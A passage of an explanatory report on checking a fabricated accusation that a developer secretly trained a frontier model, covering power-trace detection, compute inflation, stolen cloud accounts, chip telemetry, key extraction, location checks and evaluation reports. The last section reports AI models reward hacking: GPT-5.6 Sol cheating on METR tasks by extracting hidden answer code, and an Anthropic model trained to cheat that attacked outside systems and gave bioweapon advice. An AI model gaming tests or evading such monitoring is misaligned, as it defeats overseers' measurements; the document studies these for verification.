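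Those results need a meter that takes at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detector caught only a third of the runs. The power readings in the file on D might well be hourly, and hourly readings don't show the rhythm at all. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training at that resolution as a large and fairly steady load, and inference as a load that varies at random with demand. Steady hourly readings are therefore a hint of training, but D's cluster would also produce them if it spent the month working through a long queue of customers' documents.

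An accuser with better readings could still mislead by choosing among them. Thirty days contain 8,640 five-minute windows, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce about 86 false alarms at an innocent site. The accuser could report only the three most incriminating ones without altering any readings. The verifier should therefore ask for the whole month's readings.

Kimpson and colleagues also give a way to judge a longer period. For each window, they calculate p, the fraction of 5,000 simulated innocent windows that score at least as high (with a small correction). They convert p into a weight, 1/(2√p), and multiply the weights together as the windows pass. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 has a weight of about 0.7, so it reduces the product. A window with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5. The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, and five windows in a row with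 p = 0.01 would be enough to trigger it. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

Multiplying the weights assumes that an innocent site's windows are independent. If D has a harmless machine with a training-like rhythm, every window will contain the same misleading signal, and the test will count it as new evidence every five minutes. The paper acknowledges that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated than in its simulations, and recommends calibrating the test on that site's own readings. All the paper's facility-level evidence is simulated, and its model of inference has not been checked against measured traces.

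Detecting training is different from measuring how much computation took place. In their other paper, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy an A100 uses per operation. The operations that used the least energy in their tests, which multiplied zeros in a low-precision format, used 0.53 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. Operations used 2.54 picojoules each in one realistic piece of a language model and 3.21 in another. These figures exclude the power the chip draws when idle.

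An accuser can exploit that range. At 10.5 megawatts, D's servers would use about 2.7 × 10^13 joules in thirty days. Dividing this by 3.21 picojoules gives 8.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Dividing by 0.53 gives 5.1 × 10^25, well above it. Neither calculation is sound, because some of the energy kept idle circuits running. An accuser who divides by 0.53 also assumes that the servers multiplied only zeros all month, which makes the estimate about six times as large.

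The alleged 10^26 operations fail even that generous test, because D's servers would have had only 0.27 picojoules for each one, about half the energy used by the least energy-intensive operation in the experiments. D's chips are newer than the A100 and probably more efficient, so the comparison is rough, but it gives the verifier a second reason to doubt the figure, one that doesn't rely on the chips' advertised speed.

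The same paper also shows the limits of what D can prove with a power meter. In its worst-case calculation for an A100, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. In a test, the researchers hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity without raising an alarm. A great many innocent machines will therefore have power data consistent with a secret run, so such data should count for almost nothing as evidence of one.

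### Inflating the figures

Baker and colleagues describe "inflated compute use attacks", which a guilty developer might use to hide work from compute accounting. If the developer overstates how much compute its declared work used, it can secretly use the surplus chip-hours for other work.

The paper lists three ways a developer could exaggerate how much computation it ran, and proposes a defence against each. The developer might claim to have run the same job more times than it did, so the verifier would search for duplicate jobs. It might declare a program containing calculations that never ran, so the verifier would inspect the code and check that the resulting model is as good as one trained with the claimed compute should be. Or it might declare inference whose answers it could predict without running the whole model, so the verifier would require intermediate results that the verifier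 can reproduce. Baker and colleagues think calculations that never ran would be the hardest to catch.

An outsider who wants to incriminate D would exaggerate the forbidden job instead of the permitted ones. The paper does not discuss this, so this paragraph is inferred from its work on hiding. A developer that is hiding something must keep its inflated figures within its real capacity, or the totals will not add up. An accuser wants the largest number that people will believe and can easily exceed that capacity, so the capacity check is a better defence against framing than against hiding.

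The accuser is also likely to have less to show than a developer that inflates its declared work, because the developer has real programs and models to hand over. Training normally produces checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model along the way. A verifier can repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints to see whether one leads to the other. The verifier should ask the accuser for a pair, since an outsider who invented job 4417 has none. Their absence is only weak evidence of forgery, though, because an honest informant may not have been able to copy any.

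An accuser can exaggerate a developer's compute using only genuine records. Suppose D's cluster performed about 10^25 FLOP in March. The accuser multiplies the number of chips by hours and top speed but forgets to account for utilisation, which raises the total to 2.6 × 10^25. Using the chip's speed for the wrong number format, in which it runs twice as fast, doubles this to 5.2 × 10^25. Finally, the accuser adds D's scheduler log to D's internal billing record as if they described two different jobs, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26.

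Each of these steps could be an honest mistake. A verifier can find them by asking for the full calculation, including how many chips were used, for how many hours, at what speed, in which format and at what utilisation, and whether any two records describe the same job. The verifier can also ask which operations the accuser counted. Training programs often repeat calculations because that is quicker than storing the results, and Baker and colleagues distinguish a count of every operation the hardware performed from one that excludes the repeats.

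### Odd usage with an innocent cause

Kimpson and colleagues' detector responds to a repeating schedule, whatever causes it. They warn that bulk evaluation of a model, servers that only read customers' prompts, and programs unrelated to AI could all have a training-like cycle. Somebody with access to D's cluster might also create such a cycle on purpose, although the paper considers only operators who are trying to avoid detection.

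There seems to be no public case of a developer being accused because of a pattern like this, but one misleading pattern is well documented. On a single A100, the researchers measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second from the card's own power management. It appeared whenever the workload varied, and it overlaps the frequency range they search for signs of training. They expect it to matter less in a large cluster, because separate cards would not oscillate in step. For 10,000 cards, the combined oscillation should be about 100 times that of one card, while the signal from synchronised training would be 10,000 times that of one card.

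They suggest that verifiers keep a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. An operator who has seen the list could hide its training by running it at a listed rhythm. The list helps D mainly if somebody compiled it before the accusation, because an explanation that D gives afterwards will look self-serving.

Equipment that smooths D's power use could also look suspicious. A battery that charges and discharges once a second would even out the power swings that training causes, so a verifier might think it was installed to defeat the meter. But Kimpson and colleagues note that a site may install such equipment because electricity grids struggle with rapid swings in demand. The verifier can put a second meter between the battery and the chips.

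Inefficiency alone can create a false alarm. Suppose the verifier assumes D's programs achieve 50% utilisation when they actually achieve 40%. D's declared work will then seem to need only 80% of the hours its chips were running, which leaves the equivalent of 2,000 chips unexplained for the whole month. Baker and colleagues recognise that their own method carries this risk, because a verifier who wants to leave no room for cheating will assume high efficiency. They suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice and helping inefficient developers improve.

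### A real job under the wrong name

The cases so far involved a job that never ran or a calculation that was wrong. In a staged run, the chips really do the work, and only the name on the account is false. Such a run therefore passes many of these tests. The bill and the meter readings are correct, and signed measurements from the chips would be too.

Criminals already steal cloud accounts to use their AI services often enough that security companies have a word for it, "LLMjacking". In November 2025, an intruder found login details for a company's Amazon cloud account in publicly readable storage. The intruder went from leaked login to full administrator access in eight minutes, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, reports that the intruder operated through 19 identities in the account, used AI models at the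 victim's expense and started machines with AI chips for model training. Techzine describes attempts to start large machines of this kind, and adds that the intruder created a new administrator and new access keys for existing users.

That company's records would have shown genuine requests for AI hardware under the names of its own users. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* relays another case from the security firm FortiGuard Labs, in which somebody used an old administrator key to create a new identity in the victim's account, subscribe it to AI models and begin using them. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* mentions a group called Storm-2139 that abused Microsoft's Azure AI service.

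The usual motive for such thefts is money, since criminals can resell access to the models, and none of these reports describes an attempt to incriminate the account's owner. The thefts are also very small compared with using 10,000 chips for a month. If somebody had taken over D's entire cluster for thirty days, D's customers would have lost their service and its engineers would have noticed within hours. A brief staged job is much more plausible, because it could leave an authentic log entry for the start of job 4417 on 10,000 chips, and a forger would then only have to falsify its duration.

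An outsider could also pose as D and rent chips elsewhere. Running 10,000 chips for thirty days takes 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A state or a large rival could afford that, but would find it hard to make a payment of that size without leaving a trace.

Cloud providers collect names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses, device identifiers and login times. Heim and colleagues accept that customers can fake much of this. They suggest vetting customers who want enough hardware to train a frontier model with the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients. These can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns the company.

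Such checks can show that a company exists, who claims to own it and which bank account paid, but not that its managers ordered a particular job or that the person who logged in was the one named on the account. They are also designed to catch customers who hide their identity, whereas someone framing D wants the provider to find D's name. An impostor could supply D's real address and registration number from public records or, with more patience, set up a shell company and leave documents falsely linking it to D for a diligent investigator to find. The simplest precaution is for the provider to contact D, using details it did not get from the applicant, before giving the applicant access to thousands of chips.

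### Who ordered the run?

Once the verifier knows that a run took place, it has to find out whether D ordered it. No single check is conclusive, and the strength of each check depends on how an outsider might have staged the run.

**Payment** records are most useful when somebody rented the chips. If the $14 million came from a bank account with no link to D, D probably did not place the order, although a guilty developer might pay through an intermediary. If D paid the bill, that is only weak evidence of guilt, because the owner of a stolen account also gets the bill. If the run used D's own cluster, there may be no payment, but the verifier can look for records of the internal decisions that a month on 10,000 chips would require, such as a budget, a schedule and a notice to the customers who had to move.

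**Login history** can show whether train-ops logged in from unusual devices or at unusual hours in March, and whether somebody created a new key or administrator shortly before the job. The November 2025 intrusion left both of these traces. But an employee acting on orders could also use an unfamiliar device and later blame a thief. D's story is more credible if its security staff reported the break-in before anyone accused the company.

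The **data and code** used in a training run can help show who was behind it. If the program matches a version in D's private code library and the training data match a set that D's researchers prepared in February, either D's staff were probably involved or an intruder had got much further than the scheduler. A program assembled from public code and training on public text would more likely suggest an outsider, though D's researchers may use public code too. Cloud providers cannot normally look inside a customer's job, according to Heim and colleagues, so the verifier will need D's permission, a court order or a surviving copy of the disks. Providers do meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can show when the training data arrived.

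**The weights** are what a developer would want from a training run, so tracing what happened to them is probably the most informative of these checks. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, and moving it out of a cluster shows up in the provider's traffic records. If the weights went into D's storage, D's researchers tested them in April and a product used them in June, D would find it very hard to argue that an outsider staged the run. If nobody saved the weights, the run may have been staged, but it may also have been a hardware test or a failed experiment, or D may have deleted the evidence. A forger could plant a copy in D's storage, so it matters whether anyone at D ever opened it.

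A verifier that has a model and a set of records still has to establish that the records come from training that model. A genuine model and a genuine power bill do not prove that the electricity was used to train the model. Reuel and colleagues list the verification of computing workloads among the field's open problems. Consecutive checkpoints would help, because the verifier could repeat the part of the training between them.

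**Who benefited** is the weakest check, but it can suggest where to look. A thief who wanted free computing would have taken the weights or sold access to the machines, and would have wanted to avoid discovery. Somebody framing D needs the run to be discovered. The verifier should therefore find out when and how the accuser first learned of job 4417. An accuser who described it on 2 March, before it started, would need to explain how they knew, although an employee who had seen the plans would also have known about it.

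## Checking chip telemetry and location data

An accuser whose job log fails the arithmetic can turn to data from the chips. Suppose a second file on D contains a validly signed count of the operations each chip performed in March, and a report that some of the chips have been answering messages from another country. The counts are telemetry, meaning readings that a machine sends about its own state. A signed count looks more reliable than a log line that anybody could have typed, but it goes through several steps before the verifier reads it.

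### From the counter to the verifier

Suppose one of D's chips really performed 5 × 10^20 operations in March. Ten thousand such chips would have performed 5 × 10^24, which is half the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. A forger wants to raise each chip's count to 1.1 × 10^21, which would put the cluster just over that level. The higher figure implies a utilisation of about 42%, so the capacity check would not expose the forgery.

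The count comes from a circuit that adds up events on the chip. A forger could make the circuit miscount only by changing the chip's design or working on that particular chip with specialised equipment. It would be easier to use a stolen login to run pointless arithmetic until the true count is high enough. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions irrelevant computation as something a guilty developer might add to disguise its training, but such computation would also inflate an innocent developer's total.

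Firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, reads the circuit and reports the number. Anyone who can install altered firmware can make it report a different number. Secure boot, which checks the firmware before running it, should prevent this, but the manufacturer or anyone who finds a flaw in the check could still do it.

The chip then signs the number. In the scheme the same paper describes, each chip generates its own key pair, shares the public key before measuring starts, and keeps the private key, ideally in a dedicated security module. Anyone who has copied the private key can bypass the circuit and firmware and sign any number.

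Software on the server that houses the chip sends the signed count through a network run by telecoms companies. Those companies and D's administrators, who control the server, cannot change the count without invalidating the signature, but they can delay the message, discard it or resend an old one. To guard against old messages, a verifier can send a fresh random number with each request and have the chip sign that too. Intel's attestation software generates such a number when it checks a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work). If the accuser's file contains saved reports, the verifier should ask who chose the random numbers and when. Otherwise a genuine report from a busy month could pass as one from March.

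Finally, the verifier's computer checks the signature and stores the result. The verifier's staff could store a false result, so they should also keep the signed report and let D's experts repeat the check.

### What existing chips count

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Engineers added them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. In the paper's assessment, adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to meter compute but the weakest against someone determined to cheat. Their counts are therefore only about as trustworthy as the people who run the server.

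A meter that could withstand an attack is further off. In April 2026 the paper rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", its label for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough machines. If the accuser says that the March counts came from a tamper-proof meter inside D's chips, the verifier can easily check this claim by asking the accuser to name the product.

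The paper compares two designs for a stronger meter. One scatters thousands of security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other puts an extra processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A forger would have to defeat many circuits in the first design but only one enclosure in the second, although a single enclosure is easier to protect.

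Even an accurate meter can lead to a wrong FLOP figure, because somebody has to convert its reading into FLOP. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* relays a proposal to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. But the clock keeps ticking while the chip waits for data. An accuser who multiplied the cycles by the most work the chip can do per cycle would therefore be ignoring utilisation, a mistake that can also inflate totals calculated from chip-hours.

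Counts from separate chips also don't show that the chips worked together. *Hardware-Level Governance* notes that the protected mode on GPUs like the H100 did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, so a verifier would get one report per chip. An accuser could add up the counts in ten thousand genuine reports, most of them from small jobs for unrelated customers, and call the total a training run. Records of traffic between chips would help show which ones shared a job, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists heavy traffic as a sign of both distributed training and distributed inference.

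### Why the private key matters most

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the main security issue for remote location checks is protecting the chip's private key, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Someone with the key could also fake the chip's operation counts, and would not need the chip to do either.

To frame D, however, the forger needs a key that the verifier associates with D. A key from another H100 would show only that the readings came from a genuine chip. The forger could extract a key from a machine in D's data centre, buy a used chip that the verifier's register still lists under D's name, or get a new chip registered as D's. These routes are inferences, since the papers discuss the risk of owners copying their own keys. The verifier can check for the last two by asking when D acquired each chip and whether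 D still has it.

Manufacturers try to protect keys with trusted execution environments, areas of a chip meant to be closed even to the machine's owner. These environments have a poor security record. *Hardware-Level Governance* lists attacks on Intel's SGX, an early version, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe.

In a 2025 attack called Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated newer versions of these protections on Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. That October, TEE.fail, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed how to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The team also used stolen keys to defeat the protection of AI jobs on Nvidia GPUs. This works because a GPU's protected mode relies on the protected mode of the processor beside it, according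 to Intel's documentation. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

Both attacks require access to the machine, so a forger who wanted the keys from D's chips would have to be someone who can open D's servers, or bribe someone who can. That includes D's own staff, maintenance contractors and the landlord's technicians.

The number of chips in the file is also a clue. *Hardware-Level Governance* argues that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not plausibly probe thousands of chips one by one. If the file contains signed counts from twelve of D's 10,000 chips, somebody may have stolen those twelve keys, though an honest informant might have had access to only two servers. If it contains valid counts from all 10,000, then either the counts are genuine or the forger exploited a flaw that affected every chip, controlled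 the firmware, or had help from the manufacturer.

### The law and the software

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The options include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

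The industry disagrees about whether the last option works. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. One clause calls for a report to the Commerce Department whenever the security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip "has not been illegally diverted". Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects mainly to the slow deadlines, but the wording also makes missing proof enough to trigger a report, even if there is no sign of smuggling. The clause allows reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, and it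 also covers attempted tampering. A saboteur who damaged the mechanism on D's chips could cause an official report about D, which an accuser could then quote.

Nvidia first described its location software, Fleet Intelligence, as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check chips at customers' sites.

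A program on the customer's server sends Nvidia readings on power, temperature, utilisation and errors. A separate check runs daily or on demand. In this check, the chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and Nvidia's attestation service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

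Passing the check shows that the chip is genuine and correctly configured. An accuser could wrongly present a pass as proof of the utilisation figures, which come through a program on a server that the customer's administrators control. Failing the check is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because it tests whether the configuration is up to date as well as untampered, and D might fail by being late with an update.

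### What a slow reply shows

Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from how long messages take, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a version of this method in which a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance.

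Suppose a landmark is 400 km from D's data centre and 1,000 km from the nearest country where D's chips may not go. The quickest possible reply from the data centre would take 4 milliseconds. Internet routes are seldom straight, so the real reply takes 6 milliseconds. The chip is therefore at most 600 km from the landmark and cannot be in that country.

Suppose somebody then adds 10 milliseconds of delay. The reply now takes 16 milliseconds, which raises the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark by 1,000 km to 1,600 km, far enough to include the forbidden country. D can no longer prove that its chip is outside that country, even though the chip has not moved and there is no evidence that it has.

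*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* agrees that slower replies only make a chip's location less certain. It considers this a minor problem because regulators could "assume the worst" about any chip they cannot locate. That policy works against smugglers, who would gain nothing by delaying replies. But if D is innocent, anyone who can clog its internet connection, or flood the landmarks with traffic until they stop working, can put its chips under suspicion. A careful developer might even bring suspicion on itself by keeping its data centre off the internet for security, since its chips could not answer a remote landmark. The paper asks how location checks could work in such data centres.

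Only the fastest reply matters, which helps D. If a chip answers in 6 milliseconds once on 14 March, it was within 600 km of the landmark at that moment, even if a thousand other replies that day took 16 milliseconds. A saboteur would have to delay every reply, and an accuser who shows only the slow ones is selecting the evidence. The verifier should ask for all the timings and, if they are all slow, test again over a different connection.

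The verifier also needs to know whether the software reports a limit on the chip's distance or only an estimate. Some of the methods that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reviews convert delay into an estimated distance, so an extra 10 milliseconds changes the chip's estimated location, perhaps to another country. Nvidia's tool estimates the country where a chip is running, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a weaker source, says the tool compares response times with a table of expected ones. A statement that D's chips are "probably" abroad might therefore mean only that their replies were slow.

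Faking a nearer location is harder, since no signal can travel faster than light, but estimates can still be fooled. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* treats fast replies as a bigger concern than slow ones, because a smuggler could use private fibre or a satellite link to avoid the usual internet delays. The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to fibre, and radio signals travel at nearly 300. A chip 1,500 km away on a straight radio link could therefore reply in 10 milliseconds, and a verifier who assumed fibre would place it within 1,000 km. The safe rule is to allow up to 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. D's 6-millisecond reply passes that test too, since it puts the chip within 900 km.

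Delay can therefore create a false alarm but not a false alibi, as long as the verifier uses the strict limit, the landmarks are honest and the chip's key is safe. The landmarks time the replies, and D's chip signs the reply but not the time it took, so a dishonest or hacked landmark could record 16 milliseconds for a reply that took 6. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites a method that still works when some of the landmarks are compromised, which is a good reason to have several owners run them.

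A stolen key is a more serious problem than delay because it can produce what looks like positive proof that D moved a chip. If somebody copied the key of one of D's chips into a device in the forbidden country, a landmark there would get a reply within a millisecond or two. But the real chip could still answer from D's data centre. If the verifier sent challenges from landmarks near both sites at the same moment, quick replies to both would show that the key had been copied, since one chip cannot be in both places. This test would fail if the thief had also taken the real chip offline.

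Location data are also imprecise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. An extra third of a millisecond of round-trip delay widens the limit by that much. Such data might show which country a chip is in, but could not distinguish D's data centre from a neighbouring one.

### False readings from real sensors

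Automatic penalties would make false alarms more harmful. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes proposals for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if its location cannot be confirmed. Someone who slowed D's connection could then shut down D's cluster without convincing anyone that D was guilty.

Earthquake monitoring has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* reports that researchers at the National Observatory of Athens intercepted and altered data from several common seismic instruments in a laboratory. They warned that an attack on Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains automatically, could set off false alarms. The article adds that a country could use such an attack to conceal or embellish a nuclear test. According to the article, the test-ban organisation's encrypted links make its data very hard to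 alter, but academics and other independent monitors may lack that protection.

The Athens team interfered with data on its way from the instrument. In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) tested false readings that originate inside the system. They installed a component of the kind an outside supplier might provide in a simulated NASA satellite. It passed the routine checks and later produced false readings, which the ground station accepted as coming from the star tracker, the instrument that measures which way the satellite is pointing. The ground station's logs did not record which component had produced each reading, so investigators could not have separated false readings from true ones afterwards.

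The researchers used no real satellite and assumed an attacker with inside access to the supply chain and detailed knowledge of the system. Within those limits, their experiment shows that a log can look perfect and accurately record readings that are false. A signature added at the end of the process would protect D's count only against later tampering. Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend making each component prove its identity and comparing its readings with those of other sensors and with what physics predicts.

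### When the accused distrusts the chip's maker

D may object that the company that made its chips could have forged the counts. The root of trust is the component that every later check relies on. On the H100, it consists of keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*. Nvidia's own service then checks the chip's reports. Intel offers a separate attestation service, but its GPU check sends the evidence to Nvidia's service and copies the result into Intel's report. A verifier with a certificate from each company may therefore have only Nvidia's assessment of the GPU.

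A developer outside the United States could add that the US government has power over Nvidia. Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors and kill switches, which the company denies, according to Briefly. There seems to be no public case of a chip designer falsifying telemetry to incriminate a customer. But the objection is reasonable in principle, because these systems mainly guard against a dishonest owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* explains that monitoring chips for compliance means treating their users as possible attackers. The resulting designs keep the key from D, so D cannot check what the manufacturer does with its own access.

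*Hardware-Level Governance* treats supply-chain tampering as a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one hidden flaw could affect a whole production run. It repeats a suggestion that the processor guarding the meter use a published design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that anyone can inspect it. This would answer part of D's objection, but D would still have to trust that the chips in its racks match the published design, and checking that means cutting some of them open.

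The claim that "Nvidia could have done it" still fails the four-part test because it gives no date or mechanism. But even without settling whether Nvidia is honest, the verifier could check the counts against instruments that Nvidia does not control, such as the electricity company's meter, a second power meter from another manufacturer, or network taps. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite an encouraging example. In 63 live attempts to mislead Starlink receivers with false GPS signals, the receivers held up well because they compared signals from several satellites.

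Comparing records works best for exposing large lies. If the counts show heavy use of D's chips throughout March but the electricity company's meter shows a nearly idle site, one of the two is wrong. The forger in the example, who only wants to raise a count from 5 × 10^20 to 1.1 × 10^21, is much harder to catch. The energy used per operation varied about sixfold in Kimpson and colleagues' experiments, so the same electricity use could fit either count.

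When instruments disagree, the verifier can't tell from that alone which one is false, but can narrow the list of suspects. Faking the chips' counts would take the manufacturer's help or a large number of stolen keys, while faking the electricity company's readings would take access to its meter or records. The verifier can ask which of these the accuser or D could have arranged.

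## Checking evaluation results

Even an accurate count of the computing D used would not show what the resulting model can do. The evidence of capability in the file on D is a test report in which the model gives competent help with a dangerous pathogen. The verifier has to find out whether anyone ran that test and, if so, on which model and under what conditions.

### What a test result depends on

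A capability evaluation tests a model together with everything the tester attached to it. Changing any of the conditions below can make the same model look more dangerous.

| Condition | A change that raises the apparent danger | What the verifier should request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Fine-tuning the model to give dangerous answers, or testing an unreleased version | A hash of the weights tested |
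| System prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each request) | Telling the model that nothing is off limits | The full text |
| Tools | Adding internet access or specialised software | A list of tools and a network log |
| Safeguards | Switching off the filters that block dangerous requests | The settings during the test |
| Number of attempts | Reporting only the best of many | The number of runs and every transcript |
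| Scoring rule | Giving credit for partial or forbidden solutions | The scoring program and the unscored results |

A product name is not enough to identify the model. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test. Two honest reports on "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore describe different systems.

The number of attempts affects what a reported success means. Suppose that D's model solves a task in 2% of attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 18% after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred, so an accuser who ran the model enough times could truthfully write that it solved the task. Whether that is fair depends on how much time a real attacker would lose with each failure. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can try a hundred times in an afternoon, but someone following bad laboratory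 instructions may lose weeks each time.

Larger computing budgets have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, let Anthropic's Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) while attacking simulated networks, and found that the model's results were still improving at that limit. The institute also warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, which made them easier targets than many real ones.

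Testers often choose permissive conditions for good reasons. For example, a test without safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. The result is misleading if somebody presents it as the behaviour of the product D sells.

### Three ways a test report can mislead

The simplest forgery is an invented transcript of a conversation with D's model. The forger needs only a text editor, or a chatbot that will write a convincing answer. A real test on D's servers would leave other records, such as the tester's account, the time of each request and the number of tokens processed. If D's records show no such session, either the transcript is false, D deleted the records, or the tester ran a copy of the model somewhere else. In the last case, watermarks or fingerprints may help identify the source of the text.

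A forger can also run a genuine test on the wrong model. The transcripts and scores are then authentic, and only the model's name is false. The model might be another company's, or one of D's that somebody has fine-tuned to misbehave.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the developer Anthropic, shows how much a model can change with further training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, was willing to give advice on making biological weapons. Several of the company's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly. Anthropic published this openly as research, but if somebody put a public model's name on those transcripts, the accusation would be false even though the conversations were real.

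Comparing hashes of the weights would reveal the switch, if the tester recorded a hash of the model it tested and D had committed to a hash of its own model. Without hashes, the verifier can ask both models the same ordinary questions and look for systematic differences, although light fine-tuning may leave most answers unchanged.

An accuser can mislead without forging anything, simply by leaving out the sentence that says testers had removed the safeguards. The best remedy is to get the original report from the people who ran the test. If the accuser has only a summary and can't say who wrote the original, the verifier should treat every condition in the table as unknown.

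### A time horizon with three values

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single condition can affect a result. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

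GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does. The estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

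An invented example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a test includes ten tasks that would each take a person about 20 hours, and the model solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds at 40% of these tasks, so its horizon is probably below 20 hours. If the tester discards the attempts in which the model cheated, it has solved four out of six, or 67%, which puts the horizon above 20 hours but leaves fewer tasks to support the estimate. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the horizon depends on how the model does at longer tasks, of which there may be very few.

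METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best available models, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend.

An accuser could ignore all this and quote only the largest figure, 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, while 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. OpenAI could mislead people in the other direction by quoting 11.3 hours and leaving out the cheating, which is itself a worrying finding.

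METR published all three figures and explained why it doubted them, so nobody framed OpenAI in this case. The figures would become selective evidence only if somebody repeated one without the others. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. An accuser could therefore word the tasks to encourage cheating and then count the cheating as success. The verifier should rescore the results under every reasonable scoring rule. If the model looks dangerous under only one, the accuser should have to justify that rule.

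### Attacks on real people during a test

People disagree about what the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests show about the model in ordinary use, but nobody appears to dispute what happened in the tests.

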